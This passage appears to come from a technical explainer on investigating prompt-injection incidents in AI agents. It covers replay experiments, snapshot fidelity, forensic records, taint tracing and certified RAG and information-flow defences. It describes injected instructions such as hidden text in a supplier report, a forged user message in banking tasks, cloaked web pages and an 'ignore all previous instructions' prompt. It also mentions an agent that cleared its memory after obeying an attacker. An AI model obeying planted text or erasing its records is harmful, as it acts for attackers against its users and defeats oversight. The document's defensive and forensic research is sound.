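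Across all four groups of tasks, V for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning to 0.62 when it reasoned first (95% interval for the drop, 0.22 to 0.38). With reasoning, the share of states from which only some continuations obeyed rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Other models behaved differently.

| Model and tasks | V without reasoning | V with reasoning | Continuations that obeyed, without and with reasoning |
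|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 0.91 | 0.66 | 60%, 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, messaging | 0.79 | 0.47 | 78%, 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, office | 0.88 | 0.46 | 8%, 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, travel | 0.90 | 0.35 | 49%, 44% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6%, 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and messaging | 0.52 | 0.39 | 62%, 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and messaging | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13%, 12% |

Reasoning made Qwen3-8B somewhat safer, but it made Nemotron and Gemini obey more often. Gemini's drop in V could be due to chance.

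The researchers also checked whether the different sampling settings for the two modes could explain the result for Qwen3-8B, but changing only the settings left V almost unchanged on banking tasks. The length of the reasoning does not explain it either. When the injection openly told the agent to ignore all previous instructions, the agent reasoned for about as long, but V fell only from 0.94 to 0.88. Jia and colleagues suggest that the main attack may give the agent more to weigh up because it posed as a message from the user, but they did not test this.

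For banking states with mixed outcomes, they then cut the agent's reasoning short at several points and had the agent continue four times from each cut. Across all banking states, 66 per cent of the outcome variance was fixed when the agent read the injection. That share rose to 78 per cent after 30 per cent of the reasoning, 84 per cent after half and 87 per cent after 70 per cent. So the decision formed gradually, and an investigator looking for the exact sentence that decided the run may not find one.

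The decision may not be visible in the text. In one run, the injection was an instruction to change the account password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had mentioned neither the password nor the injected text, and had concluded that the user's message was unclear and might be a test. The agent changed the password in the original run and in all four continuations from that point.

These results come from one benchmark and mostly small models. The restored states came from runs of Qwen3-8B without reasoning, so the other models in the table, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning, continued from a history they had not produced.

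### What one run can show

Jia and colleagues also calculated how often two continuations from the same state would differ in whether the model obeyed. For models that reasoned, the highest rate was 35 per cent, for Nemotron on banking tasks. Qwen3-8B's highest rate was 32 per cent, on travel tasks. Without reasoning, the continuations differed at most 10 per cent of the time for Qwen3, Nemotron and Llama 3.1, but 23 per cent of the time for Gemini.

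Repeating the run and taking the majority outcome helps identify the more likely outcome. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding it, Qwen3-8B with reasoning needed 3 runs per task on banking, 7 on messaging and 11 on travel. It needed only one on office tasks, where it rarely obeyed the adversarial prompt. Nemotron needed 17 runs per task on banking.

A single harmful run can still be enough to attribute the harm to the injection if p0 is close to zero, as when the agent would almost never pay a stranger's account without being told to. But the run does not show how likely the agent is to do it again.

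A single harmless run is weak evidence that the agent can resist the injection. An agent that obeys the injection 30 per cent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of behaving well in three runs in a row (0.7³ = 0.34). For the same reason, if an investigator replays a harmful run once and the agent refuses, the injection may still have contributed to the original outcome.

Ordinary failures vary between runs too. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents on web tasks, with the temperature at zero. Rerunning a task from the start reproduced the same failure 68.0 per cent of the time. Holding the recorded steps fixed up to a chosen point and letting the agents continue from there reproduced it 80.8 per cent of the time. Up to three fresh attempts solved at most 6.9 per cent of the tasks, so when the original failure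 disappeared, the agents had usually failed in another way.

### Comparing a changed action with an unchanged one

If an investigator changes one action and the agent then succeeds, it might have succeeded anyway on a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark for diagnoses of failed runs, use a control replay to separate these possibilities. They restore the state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a different one and let the same agent continue five times. They also restore the same state and replay the original action, again with five continuations. Their score is

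causal repair = success rate with the changed action − success rate with the original action

The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, handle product recalls and adjust stock. A program checks the final records against the correct result. Canale and Soulis kept 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. These runs averaged 66 steps.

In the control replays, the researchers restored a failed run at a random step and changed nothing, yet the agent went on to succeed 27.7 per cent of the time. Counting these successes as repairs would give credit to a method that does nothing. With the control replays subtracted, the score was −0.6 points, or practically zero.

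In one failure, the agent worked through a customer's late deliveries, but its e-mail was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models read the transcript and each proposed one change.

| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different e-mail (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 or +80 |
| Step 34: look up a certain order (Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
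| Step 34: look up another order (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: issue a larger refund (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Gemini chose a step next to the one that most models chose, but its change apparently made things worse. Five continuations are too few to support a conclusion about any single row, so the averages over all 62 failures are more informative.

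### Diagnoses from the transcript alone

In this test, the models were given the whole transcript and told that the run had failed, but not why. Grok 4.7 did best, with an average causal repair of 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with 32.3. No difference between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were never repaired by any model.

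Choosing the same step as other models did not guarantee a successful repair. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the most common choice on 87 per cent of the failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth in causal repair. The correlation between the agreement and repair rankings was 0.43. Diagnoses also varied when repeated, and GPT-6 Luna chose the same step in 74 per cent of cases when it diagnosed the same failures a second time.

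Benchmarks that score diagnoses against human labels can make finding the decisive step look easier than it is. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step matches 67 to 96 per cent of the labels without reading the run. In their own collection of 596 failures, replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others the agent had given up, and the label marks where it stopped. On the 66 confirmed cases, the rule did little better than chance. In ReplayRCA, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step reduced its causal repair from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

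Patterns across many transcripts can also mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, 84.9 per cent of the successful attacks had reached the agent through the response of an online service. This does not show that such responses are especially dangerous, because the collection's designers had placed the hostile text there in 84.6 per cent of the tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local files.

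A successful repair does not necessarily show where the original mistake was. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could fix the run, and both would count as correct diagnoses.

Their failures are ordinary mistakes and involve no hostile text. After an injection, correcting one action may not be enough, because the attacker's instruction stays in the agent's history and the agent may follow it later. An investigator who uses a transcript to pick a suspect passage should therefore also replay the run with that passage removed.

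## When the original run cannot be repeated

To replay a run, an investigator needs the model, files, web pages and accounts as they were during the original run. Weeks later, some of these have usually changed. For example, the purchasing manager might discover the white text in the supplier's report only after the provider has replaced the model that recommended the supplier.

Fresh runs are enough to estimate p1 and p0, provided that each possible answer is as likely as it was in the original run. They do not have to reproduce the original answer word for word. Ordinary randomness does not affect these probabilities, but a new model or an edited web page can.

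### Variation on the provider's servers

The outputs of hosted models vary even at temperature zero because of rounding and batching. A server adds up long lists of numbers in blocks and combines the subtotals. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the batch size affects how the server splits a list into blocks, and therefore where it rounds. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can decide which token the software picks when two are almost equally likely, and all later text builds on that choice.

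*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this variation, measured across several models and processors, was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The server's rounding is therefore unlikely to have changed the verdict if the assistant was almost certain to recommend the supplier, but it could have done so in a borderline case.

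Setting the random seed does not solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed fixes the random draws, but preventing the rounding differences requires software whose arithmetic is the same for every batch. SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers, has such a mode, but the operator must switch it on.

A server with a single user can also give two different answers to the same request. Servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed, so that they can respond faster to a second request with the same opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran each request alone, so other users could not affect it. The answers repeated exactly when this storage was off but could differ when it was on, because the server then computed fewer of the request's tokens in one pass. An investigator who resends the original request may get a different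 answer just because the server has processed that text before.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three requests to a hosted model with identical text and the same seed. None of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched, whereas a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. Still, anyone who needs identical answers from a hosted model should first check that the service can produce them.

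### What a snapshot can leave out

A snapshot is a saved copy of an agent's state, such as its files, its databases and the conversation so far. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp published a test of whether identical snapshots lead to identical continuations. They used 24 states from a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. A fixed script replaced the model, so the model could not cause differences. For each state, the researchers compared the live run with five copies restored from the snapshot.

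The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states. But they differed from the live run in 9 states when 5 per cent of tool calls failed, and in 20 states when 20 per cent failed.

The snapshots had not recorded the random-number generator's position in its sequence. The generator produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a given seed, and the environment uses the next number to decide whether a tool call fails. The live run had already used some of these numbers by the time of the snapshot, but every copy started again from the first. The copies therefore met the same failures as each other, but not the same ones as the live run. When the researchers also saved and restored the generator's position, the copies matched the live run in all 24 states.

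At the lower failure rate, 15 states agreed even without this correction, mostly by luck. The continuations averaged about seven tool calls, and two unrelated continuations of that length have a 49 per cent chance (0.95¹⁴) of containing no failures. The researchers calculated that unrelated random numbers would produce differences in about 45 per cent of states at the lower failure rate and 84 per cent at the higher one, and they observed 38 and 83 per cent.

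The script retried failed calls, and every continuation reached the same final result. Someone who compared only final results would have missed the problem. A real agent might give up after a failed call or try another tool, but the experiment did not test this.

### Exact and distributional replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who draws conclusions from replays should publish a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. The reference can be the live run or one rebuilt by executing the recorded steps again. Agreement among restored runs is not enough, because they may all lack the same piece of state. None of the replay methods the researchers reviewed came with such a measurement.

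The certificate can cover two kinds of replay. In an exact replay, the restored run matches the reference at every step, including random events such as tool failures. In a distributional replay, individual runs may differ, but each outcome is as likely as it was in the original system.

Distributional replay is enough if an investigator wants to know how often the banking agent pays 51.0 instead of 50.0 after reading the planted subject line. To certify the replay, she could compare 100 continuations from restored states with 100 that never passed through a snapshot, and check that the rates of wrong payments differ by less than a margin she chose in advance. If she wants to know what this particular run would have done with a clean subject line, she needs exact replay. Even then, the answer depends on how the model's random draws carry over to a changed input, and no experiment can settle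 that.

After a real incident, there is only one original continuation to compare with, so a company has to measure its certificate beforehand, on test runs. A perfect score does not prove that every future replay will be faithful. If copies match the live run in 24 of 24 randomly chosen states, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not choose their states at random, so even that limit does not strictly apply to their experiment.

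### Replaying 71 failed runs

Whether a replay counts as successful also depends on what the investigator compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took all 71 failures from 147 archived runs of an agent based on a 2024 version of GPT-4o and executed the recorded code again without the model. The runs took place in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as e-mail, payments and music. One replay condition used the declared settings, including the random seed, and the other also reset the random-number generator before every step. They ran each condition twice and accepted a replay only if both attempts matched the archive.

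| What had to match | Accepted with the declared settings | Accepted with the generator reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, databases and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Databases and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

With the declared settings, 29 replays failed the strictest check. In 25 of them, the first mismatch was in printed text about the expiry of a login credential. When Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code anyway, 24 of the 25 ended with the right databases and verdict, and one timed out. In the other four, the databases themselves differed, for example in their password-reset codes.

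An investigator who only wants to know whether the recorded actions lead to a particular payment could therefore ignore the expiry times. If a model were choosing the actions, the expiry times would matter, because the changed text would be in the model's input and might affect its choices.

One of the 42 accepted replays shows that even the strictest check can miss a difference from the original run. The recorded code logged in repeatedly but printed only the first credential. All the logins in the archive produced the same credential, but the replay with the declared settings produced 20 different ones. The researchers then added a few steps that logged out the latest credential and used the first one to change a playlist. The first credential still worked in the replay with different credentials. In the replay with the generator reset, the logout cancelled the only credential, as it would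 have in the original, so the app refused the change. Comparing the databases could not reveal this difference because the app kept its list of cancelled credentials in memory.

This is one case from an old version of AppWorld, chosen to explain the mechanism. It does not show how often such differences occur, but anyone who continues a run from a restored state should check whatever the next steps depend on.

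### Inboxes, accounts and models that have changed

An agent also depends on things outside the system that runs it. An assistant that summarised an inbox on Monday will find different messages there on Friday, perhaps including replies to e-mails it sent. A web page may have new prices, or its owner may have removed the attacker's text. If the investigator has saved copies, she can feed them to the agent, but they cover only the requests the agent made in the original run. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's small test with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had diverged from the original run, so the recording soon had no matching answers.

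Actions that cannot be undone cause a different problem. If the banking agent runs again on the user's real account, it finds the payment of 51.0 among the recent transactions. It may stop because the payment has already been made, or it may pay a second time. The investigator needs a copy of the account from before the payment and stand-in tools that return realistic results without moving money.

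Providers also withdraw old versions of their models. The purchasing manager can give the supplier's report to the successor, but the resulting p1 and p0 describe the successor rather than the withdrawn version. The two can differ greatly, as the AI reviewers that Tomazini and colleagues tested did. A company that runs an open model can avoid this problem by keeping the model's files and the software that runs it.

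An attacker may show different content on a second visit, a practice called cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a website can choose what to show based on how the visiting program identifies itself, its internet address, or whether it runs the page's scripts. An investigator who opens the page in an ordinary browser may then see a harmless version. Web archives can miss the malicious version too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched the archive Common Crawl for injections, and acknowledges that it would miss any that a site shows only to particular AI agents. Because a harmless page on a second visit is weak evidence about what the agent read, the investigator needs a copy of the text that the agent received.

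### What an agent leaves on disk

The computer may still hold a good record of a run that cannot be repeated. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can send e-mails, control a browser and execute commands. They installed it on a virtual machine, had it carry out a series of actions, saved the whole disk after each one and compared successive copies to see which files had changed.

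The session transcripts were the richest source, containing the user's messages, each tool call with its details and result, and whatever reasoning the model's provider disclosed. OpenClaw also stores files that users send it, so if a user had sent the valve supplier's report, the investigator could probably recover the file, including the white text. Deleting a session only renames its transcript, so the text usually remains on disk.

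OpenClaw keeps a separate log of what the program does, and deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts up. An investigator should therefore copy the disk before restarting the assistant. If a tool call appears in the log but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript.

The most serious gap in the record is the model's full input. For each request, OpenClaw combines the standing instructions, tool descriptions, memory files and conversation into one text, but does not save it. Investigators can partly rebuild it. For example, the transcript records a memory file's content when the agent reads or edits it, but does not record changes the user made directly to the file. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, so the hostile text may no longer have been in the model's input when the harmful action occurred.

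The disclosed reasoning is also incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning and an encrypted version that the investigator cannot read. Even a full account of the reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

If a complete record of the model's input does not contain the suspect text, the text cannot have affected the output. If a tool result contains the text and the agent sends money to the account named there in the next step, there is good reason to suspect the text. But the transcript alone cannot show what the agent would have done without it. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of routine checks instead. A change in the agent's behaviour after it reads hostile text may be the same kind of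 variation.

### Tracing hostile text through the records

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that automates part of this work. It searches the records of a finished run for links between sources (tools that may return text from strangers) and sinks (tools that can do harm, such as by sending an e-mail or executing code). It also tracks text that the agent stores in memory and uses days later in another session.

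For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint looks for signs that content from a source has reached it:

1. It checks for a unique code, which it added to the source's text when the agent first read it.
2. It measures how much of the wording of the source and the call overlaps.
3. It compares their meaning, to catch paraphrases.
4. It repeats the comparison with short sections of the source, in case a long page contains only one hostile sentence.

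Hostile text can also determine an action without appearing in it. In one of the researchers' examples, a search result tells an agent to submit all its findings to a certain website, and the agent does so in a message that contains only the findings. So if the four checks find nothing, NeuroTaint uses another model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if neutral text had replaced the source and the rest of the history had stayed the same.

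NeuroTaint does not run the agent on the altered history. A judging model predicts what the agent would have done, and Cai and colleagues call this prediction counterfactual evidence. The confidence score is also that model's estimate. Someone who can still run the agent should test the prediction.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had built for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from a source was supposed to reach or influence the sink. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200, for a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. FIDES, which is designed to enforce rules while an agent runs, flagged 54 per cent of the first 200 and 53 per cent of the others, so it was no better than chance for this purpose. NeuroTaint relied on the judging model for 40 scenarios with hidden influence and detected 37 of them.

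These scores measure agreement with the scenarios' design. A scenario counted as positive if the researchers wrote it so that the source should influence the sink, whether or not removing the source would have changed the agent's action. The even split also makes an alarm look more trustworthy than it would be in practice. If hostile text influenced only 1 in 100 calls, the same error rates would produce about eight false alarms for every correct one. The true ratio might be better, because most false alarms came from scenarios designed to be difficult, such as those in which the agent wrote about the source's topic without using the source.

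Tracing an action to a source also does not show that the action was justified. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory may cause a payment without being a good reason for it.

### What to record beforehand

An investigator cannot recover most of the missing information after the event. A company that may have to explain its agents' actions should therefore keep the following records.

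| Record | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| The complete input to the model at every step, including standing instructions, tool descriptions and memory | Confirm that the suspect text reached the model, and prepare a clean version |
| Web pages, e-mails and files exactly as the agent received them | Rule out cloaking and later edits |
| The model version, its settings and, for an open model, the model itself | Draw fresh runs from the same probabilities |
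| Every tool call and its result, with the time | Find the harmful step, and supply the same results again |
| Databases and accounts as they were before each risky action | Continue from a point before the damage |
| The position of every random-number generator under the company's control | Replay random events such as tool failures |
| Outputs for ordinary cases without hostile text | Estimate p0 if the model is no longer available |

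The company should store these records where the agent cannot change them. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its logs. In the AgentTracer example, the agent cleared its working memory after following the attacker's instruction. Wang and colleagues found reports of protection against tampering for only a few of the systems they surveyed. Detailed records also contain private e-mails and account data, so the company has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

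### Estimating from past cases

Suppose the manager's company has lost access to the model but kept the results of 60 earlier assessments. In each one, the same model received the same request about a similar supplier, and none of the files contained hidden text. The model gave a favourable verdict in 57 of them, so the estimate of p0, the probability of a favourable verdict with the clean version, is 57/60 = 0.95.

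Nobody can measure p1 any more. However, the hidden text asked for a favourable verdict, so it may be reasonable to assume that it did not make one less likely on average, which means that p1 is at least 0.95. The probability of necessity is at most (1 − p0)/p1, and this limit is largest when p1 is as small as possible:

probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p0) / p0 = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053

So there is at most about a 5 per cent chance that the favourable verdict depended on the hidden text. Allowing for the limited number of past cases raises that limit to about 16 per cent, because the 95% interval for 57 of 60 starts at 0.863, and using that value for p0 gives 0.137/0.863. At the same rate of favourable verdicts, this cautious limit would be 31 per cent with 20 past cases and 10 per cent with 200.

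The assumption about p1 could be wrong, because an assistant that detects hidden text may rate the supplier lower. If that reduced p1 to 0.5, the limit would double from 5 to 10 per cent. The manager can check the original answer for signs of this, such as a warning about the text.

A verdict that was rare in past cases is harder to interpret without knowing p1. If none of the 60 clean cases ended favourably, p0 is probably below 0.06. The probability that the hidden text was necessary is then at least 0.88 if p1 is 0.5, but the lower limit falls to about 0.40 if p1 is only 0.1. We cannot tell from the one favourable verdict on record which value of p1 is closer to the truth, but we might be able to tell from earlier tests of similar attacks on the same model.

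### Cases that are not comparable

The calculation treats the supplier as a random pick from the same group as the 60 past cases. If those suppliers had excellent safety records and this one had just recalled a batch of valves, their rate of favourable verdicts would be a poor guide to what the model would have written about this supplier's clean file. The model version, the wording of the request and the length of the documents have to be similar too.

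Suppliers who hide instructions may also differ from other suppliers in ways that the company cannot see. Suppose that 95 of every 100 suppliers are strong enough to get a favourable verdict without a hidden instruction, and the other 5 get one only with it. If strong and weak suppliers are equally likely to hide text, the instruction was necessary for 5 per cent of the favourable verdicts on files with hidden text. But if 1 per cent of the strong suppliers and 10 per cent of the weak ones hide text, the weak suppliers account for 0.5 of every 1.45 files with hidden text. The instruction was then necessary for 34 per cent of these verdicts, even though the 60 clean cases would look the same.

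The company can reduce this problem by choosing past cases that match the supplier on price, safety record and delivery times. It should choose them without looking at the verdicts, so that it can't select cases that support the answer it wants.

### When the answer is "cannot be determined"

Past cases give no useful limits if the verdict was favourable in half of them or fewer. If it was favourable in 30 of 60, p0 is 0.5 and the upper limit, (1 − p0)/p0, is 1. The lower limit is 0 because p1 might be no higher than p0. So the hidden text may have been necessary for the verdict or may have had no effect. Unless someone can run the original model or find good evidence about p1, the investigator should report that the cause cannot be determined.

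The same finding is appropriate if the model is gone and no comparable cases exist, or if nobody kept the input and the suspect page may have shown the agent something else. The investigator should name the missing record, because someone else may still have it. For example, the supplier may have earlier versions of the report, and a backup may contain a log that the assistant has since deleted.

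"Cannot be determined" does not mean that the hidden text was harmless. Even if it is unclear whether an instruction caused a payment, the company still has reason to block the account and correct the payment. The manager can choose a supplier now without knowing why the old model recommended the one it did. She can remove the hidden text, ask a current model for a new assessment and check it against the report.

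## Designs that limit what hostile text can change

Some developers build systems so that hostile text can reach only certain parts of the computation. An investigator who knows the design can then rule out an effect on the other parts, even when nobody can repeat the run. For example, a system can answer from each source separately and then combine the answers, or it can track which data came from untrusted sources and keep that data away from important decisions.

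### A vote among ten passages

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they look up relevant passages on the web or in a database and give them to the model with the question. The model normally reads all the passages at once, so an instruction in one can change how it treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, in which the model reads each passage separately.

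Suppose the purchasing manager asks whether valve type A or valve type B is better for hot steam, and the assistant finds ten passages on different websites. The model answers from each passage without seeing the other nine. Seven answers favour A and two favour B. The remaining passage contains no answer, so the model abstains.

A hostile passage can change only its own vote. If at most two passages are hostile, the worst case is that both voted for A and would have voted for B with different text. A would then still win, 5 to 4, so the manager can conclude that the hostile passages did not change the result, even without knowing which ones they are. If three passages may be hostile, the worst case is 4 to 5 and the guarantee fails. The clean passages may still support A, but the vote no longer proves that they do.

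Moving one vote from A to B reduces the lead by two, so A's lead has to be more than twice the number of hostile passages. Xiang and colleagues need a smaller lead in their tests because they start from passages they know to be clean. An attacker who adds passages to these can add votes for B but cannot take any from A, so the lead only has to exceed the number of hostile passages. The manager sees a final count that may mix clean and hostile votes, so she needs the larger lead. She also has to assume a maximum number of hostile passages, because the vote doesn't show how many there are.

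### Combining answers in free text

Votes are easy to count when the model chooses between fixed options, but with free text, software would have to recognise that "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer. RobustRAG has two ways to avoid this problem.

The keyword method extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. For short answers, it keeps a keyword that appears in at least a fifth of the answers or in at least three, whichever is fewer. The model then answers the question again from the kept keywords, without the passages.

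Suppose nine clean passages and one hostile passage each produce an answer, and a keyword must appear in at least two answers to survive. A word in two or more clean answers always survives. A word in no clean answer never survives, because it can appear only in the hostile answer. The attacker can therefore affect only words that appear in exactly one clean answer, which survive if the hostile answer repeats them. To certify a question, the researchers try every combination of these words, have the model answer from each resulting keyword list, and check that all the answers are correct. If there are more than 15 such words, they treat the question as uncertified.

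The decoding method combines the passages while the model writes. For each new token, the software computes the model's probabilities from each passage separately, then adds them across passages. A hostile passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, because no probability exceeds 1. If the top token's total exceeds the next-highest total by more than a set margin, the software writes that token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages.

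### Certified accuracy and its cost

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which the researchers can prove that the answer is correct whatever the hostile passages contain. The proof therefore also holds against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The table shows results for the model Llama 2 7B with ten passages, at most one of them hostile. RobustRAG used a simple vote for the multiple-choice questions and the keyword method for the rest.

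| Task | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| News questions, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| General questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies (quality score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

RobustRAG's accuracy against real attacks was much higher than its certified accuracy. When the researchers put a prompt injection into one of the ten passages, it still gave a correct short answer to 64 per cent of the news questions, compared with 1 per cent for the ordinary system. The certified figure is only 34 per cent because it covers the worst text anyone could write.

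In tests with another model, Mistral 7B, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. The increase was less than tenfold, despite the ten calls, because the model reads only one passage in each call. In one test, letting the model read passages in groups of three recovered a 7-point loss of accuracy. But a hostile passage then controls the answer from its whole group, so the researchers could certify fewer questions.

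The method works only if more passages contain the answer than are hostile. When five of the ten passages were hostile, certified accuracy fell to zero. RobustRAG would therefore help little in finding the valve recall, which the supplier disclosed in a single footnote. Splitting the annual report into passages would produce one vote for the recall and many abstentions, and one hostile passage could cancel that vote. Questions that require facts from several passages are also difficult, and Xiang and colleagues leave them for future work. The passages should come from independent sources, since a supplier who runs ten websites could cast all ten votes.

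### Comparing the texts themselves

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare the retrieved texts with each other before the model answers, so the model has to answer only once. Their method retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible combinations of three. It represents the meaning of each combination as a point in space and looks for the combination at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points. The model then receives a weighted average of the numerical representations of the three texts in that combination.

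If one of the eight texts is false, 35 of the 56 combinations leave it out, so most combinations are clean. If two are false, only 20 combinations are clean, and the guarantee no longer applies. The tests used a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, which rounds down to one false text in eight.

| Test with Mistral 7B and one false text in eight | PRA-RAG: correct, attacker's answer | RobustRAG: correct, attacker's answer |
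|---|---|---|
| General questions (Natural Questions) | 62%, 1% | 66%, 9% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 37%, 3% | 56%, 24% |

PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer less often in these tests but also gave fewer correct answers. It took about 6 seconds per question, and RobustRAG took about 26. Xiang and colleagues had measured less than 2 seconds for RobustRAG's short answers with the same model, so the difference in speed may depend on how each group set up its test.

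PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker. It limits the angle by which false texts can move the chosen point, but Tan and colleagues do not prove that the answer stays the same within that limit. For Mistral 7B on the general questions, the limit averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, in the test shown above. To conclude that the chosen combination is clean, they also have to assume that combinations with a false text lie well apart from the others. An attacker might break this assumption by writing a false text that closely resembles the true ones. Tan and colleagues designed PRA-RAG for false texts rather than injected instructions.

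### Labels and non-interference

An agent that handles e-mail rarely has ten sources for the same fact, but its developer can still control which data may influence its actions. An integrity label marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. The user's request is trusted, and an e-mail from a stranger is not. Anything the system derives from both is untrusted. Before a protected action, such as a payment, the software checks the decision's label and blocks the action if the decision is untrusted. The labels stay attached to the data during the run, whereas NeuroTaint is designed to reconstruct afterwards which data influenced which actions.

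A system has non-interference if changing the untrusted data cannot change a protected action. The probabilities p1 and p0 are then equal for that action. Equal probabilities alone do not show whether hostile text caused the decision in a single run, but the text cannot have caused it if it never reached the part of the system that made the decision.

### One e-mail task in two systems

Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to summarise her three latest e-mails and send the summary to her colleague. One of the e-mails contains an instruction to forward her price negotiations to a stranger.

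FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, would proceed as follows:

1. The planner, a model that chooses the tool calls, asks for the three e-mails. So far it has read only trusted text.
2. FIDES labels the text of the e-mails as untrusted, stores it under a name such as "emails_0" and shows the planner only that name.
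3. The planner asks a second model, which has no access to tools, to summarise emails_0. FIDES stores the summary under another name and labels it as untrusted too.
4. The planner requests a message to the colleague with the stored summary as its text. FIDES checks that the decision to send and the choice of recipient are trusted, inserts the summary and sends the message.

The hidden instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot forward anything. The instruction can still ruin the summary, as in Costa and colleagues' example of an e-mail with instructions to make the summary empty. A stricter policy could forbid the agent from sending untrusted text, but then the agent could not do what the manager asked.

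FIDES can also label data by who may read it. If three people may read one document and only two of them may read another, only those two may receive text based on both. This limits what an attacker can steal by manipulating the agent.

CaMeL, another system of this kind, plans the whole task in advance. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes how a model that does not directly read untrusted data writes a program for the task. For the manager's request, the program would fetch the three e-mails, have a second model summarise them and send the summary to the colleague. CaMeL then runs the program, tracks the labels and checks its security policy before each sensitive tool call. The hidden instruction cannot add a forwarding step because the program already exists when CaMeL opens the e-mail. As with FIDES, however, the instruction can affect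 the summary.

Some tasks require the agent to decide what to do after reading. If the manager wants it to check her e-mails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to her calendar, the planner needs some information from those e-mails. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and show the planner only that answer. Costa and colleagues argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy could allow the agent to act on it.

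This restriction prevents the attacker from giving the planner new instructions, but it does not make the yes-or-no answer reliable. If the manager asks whether the supplier's report discloses a recall, the supplier can hide one just by getting the second model to output "no".

### A proof for random outputs

The proof for FIDES assumes the model always gives the same output for the same input. It also concerns secrets rather than hostile instructions. It shows that secret data cannot flow directly to places outsiders can read, but leaves open what outsiders could infer from the agent's choice of tools.

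Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value, including the agent's conversation with the model, carries a label. They proved a result for models with random outputs and checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

If two inputs differ only in their untrusted data and every run finishes, the theorem implies that each possible trusted result has the same probability with both inputs. This holds for every agent written in the language without exceptions to the labels, even if the model writes and executes new code. It does not require the model to recognise or resist an injection.

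The theorem allows a difference when some runs do not finish, for example because a policy check stops them. If d1 is the share of unfinished runs with the hostile text and d0 the share with the clean version, then

½ × (sum of the differences in probability over all trusted results) ≤ (d1 + d0) / 2

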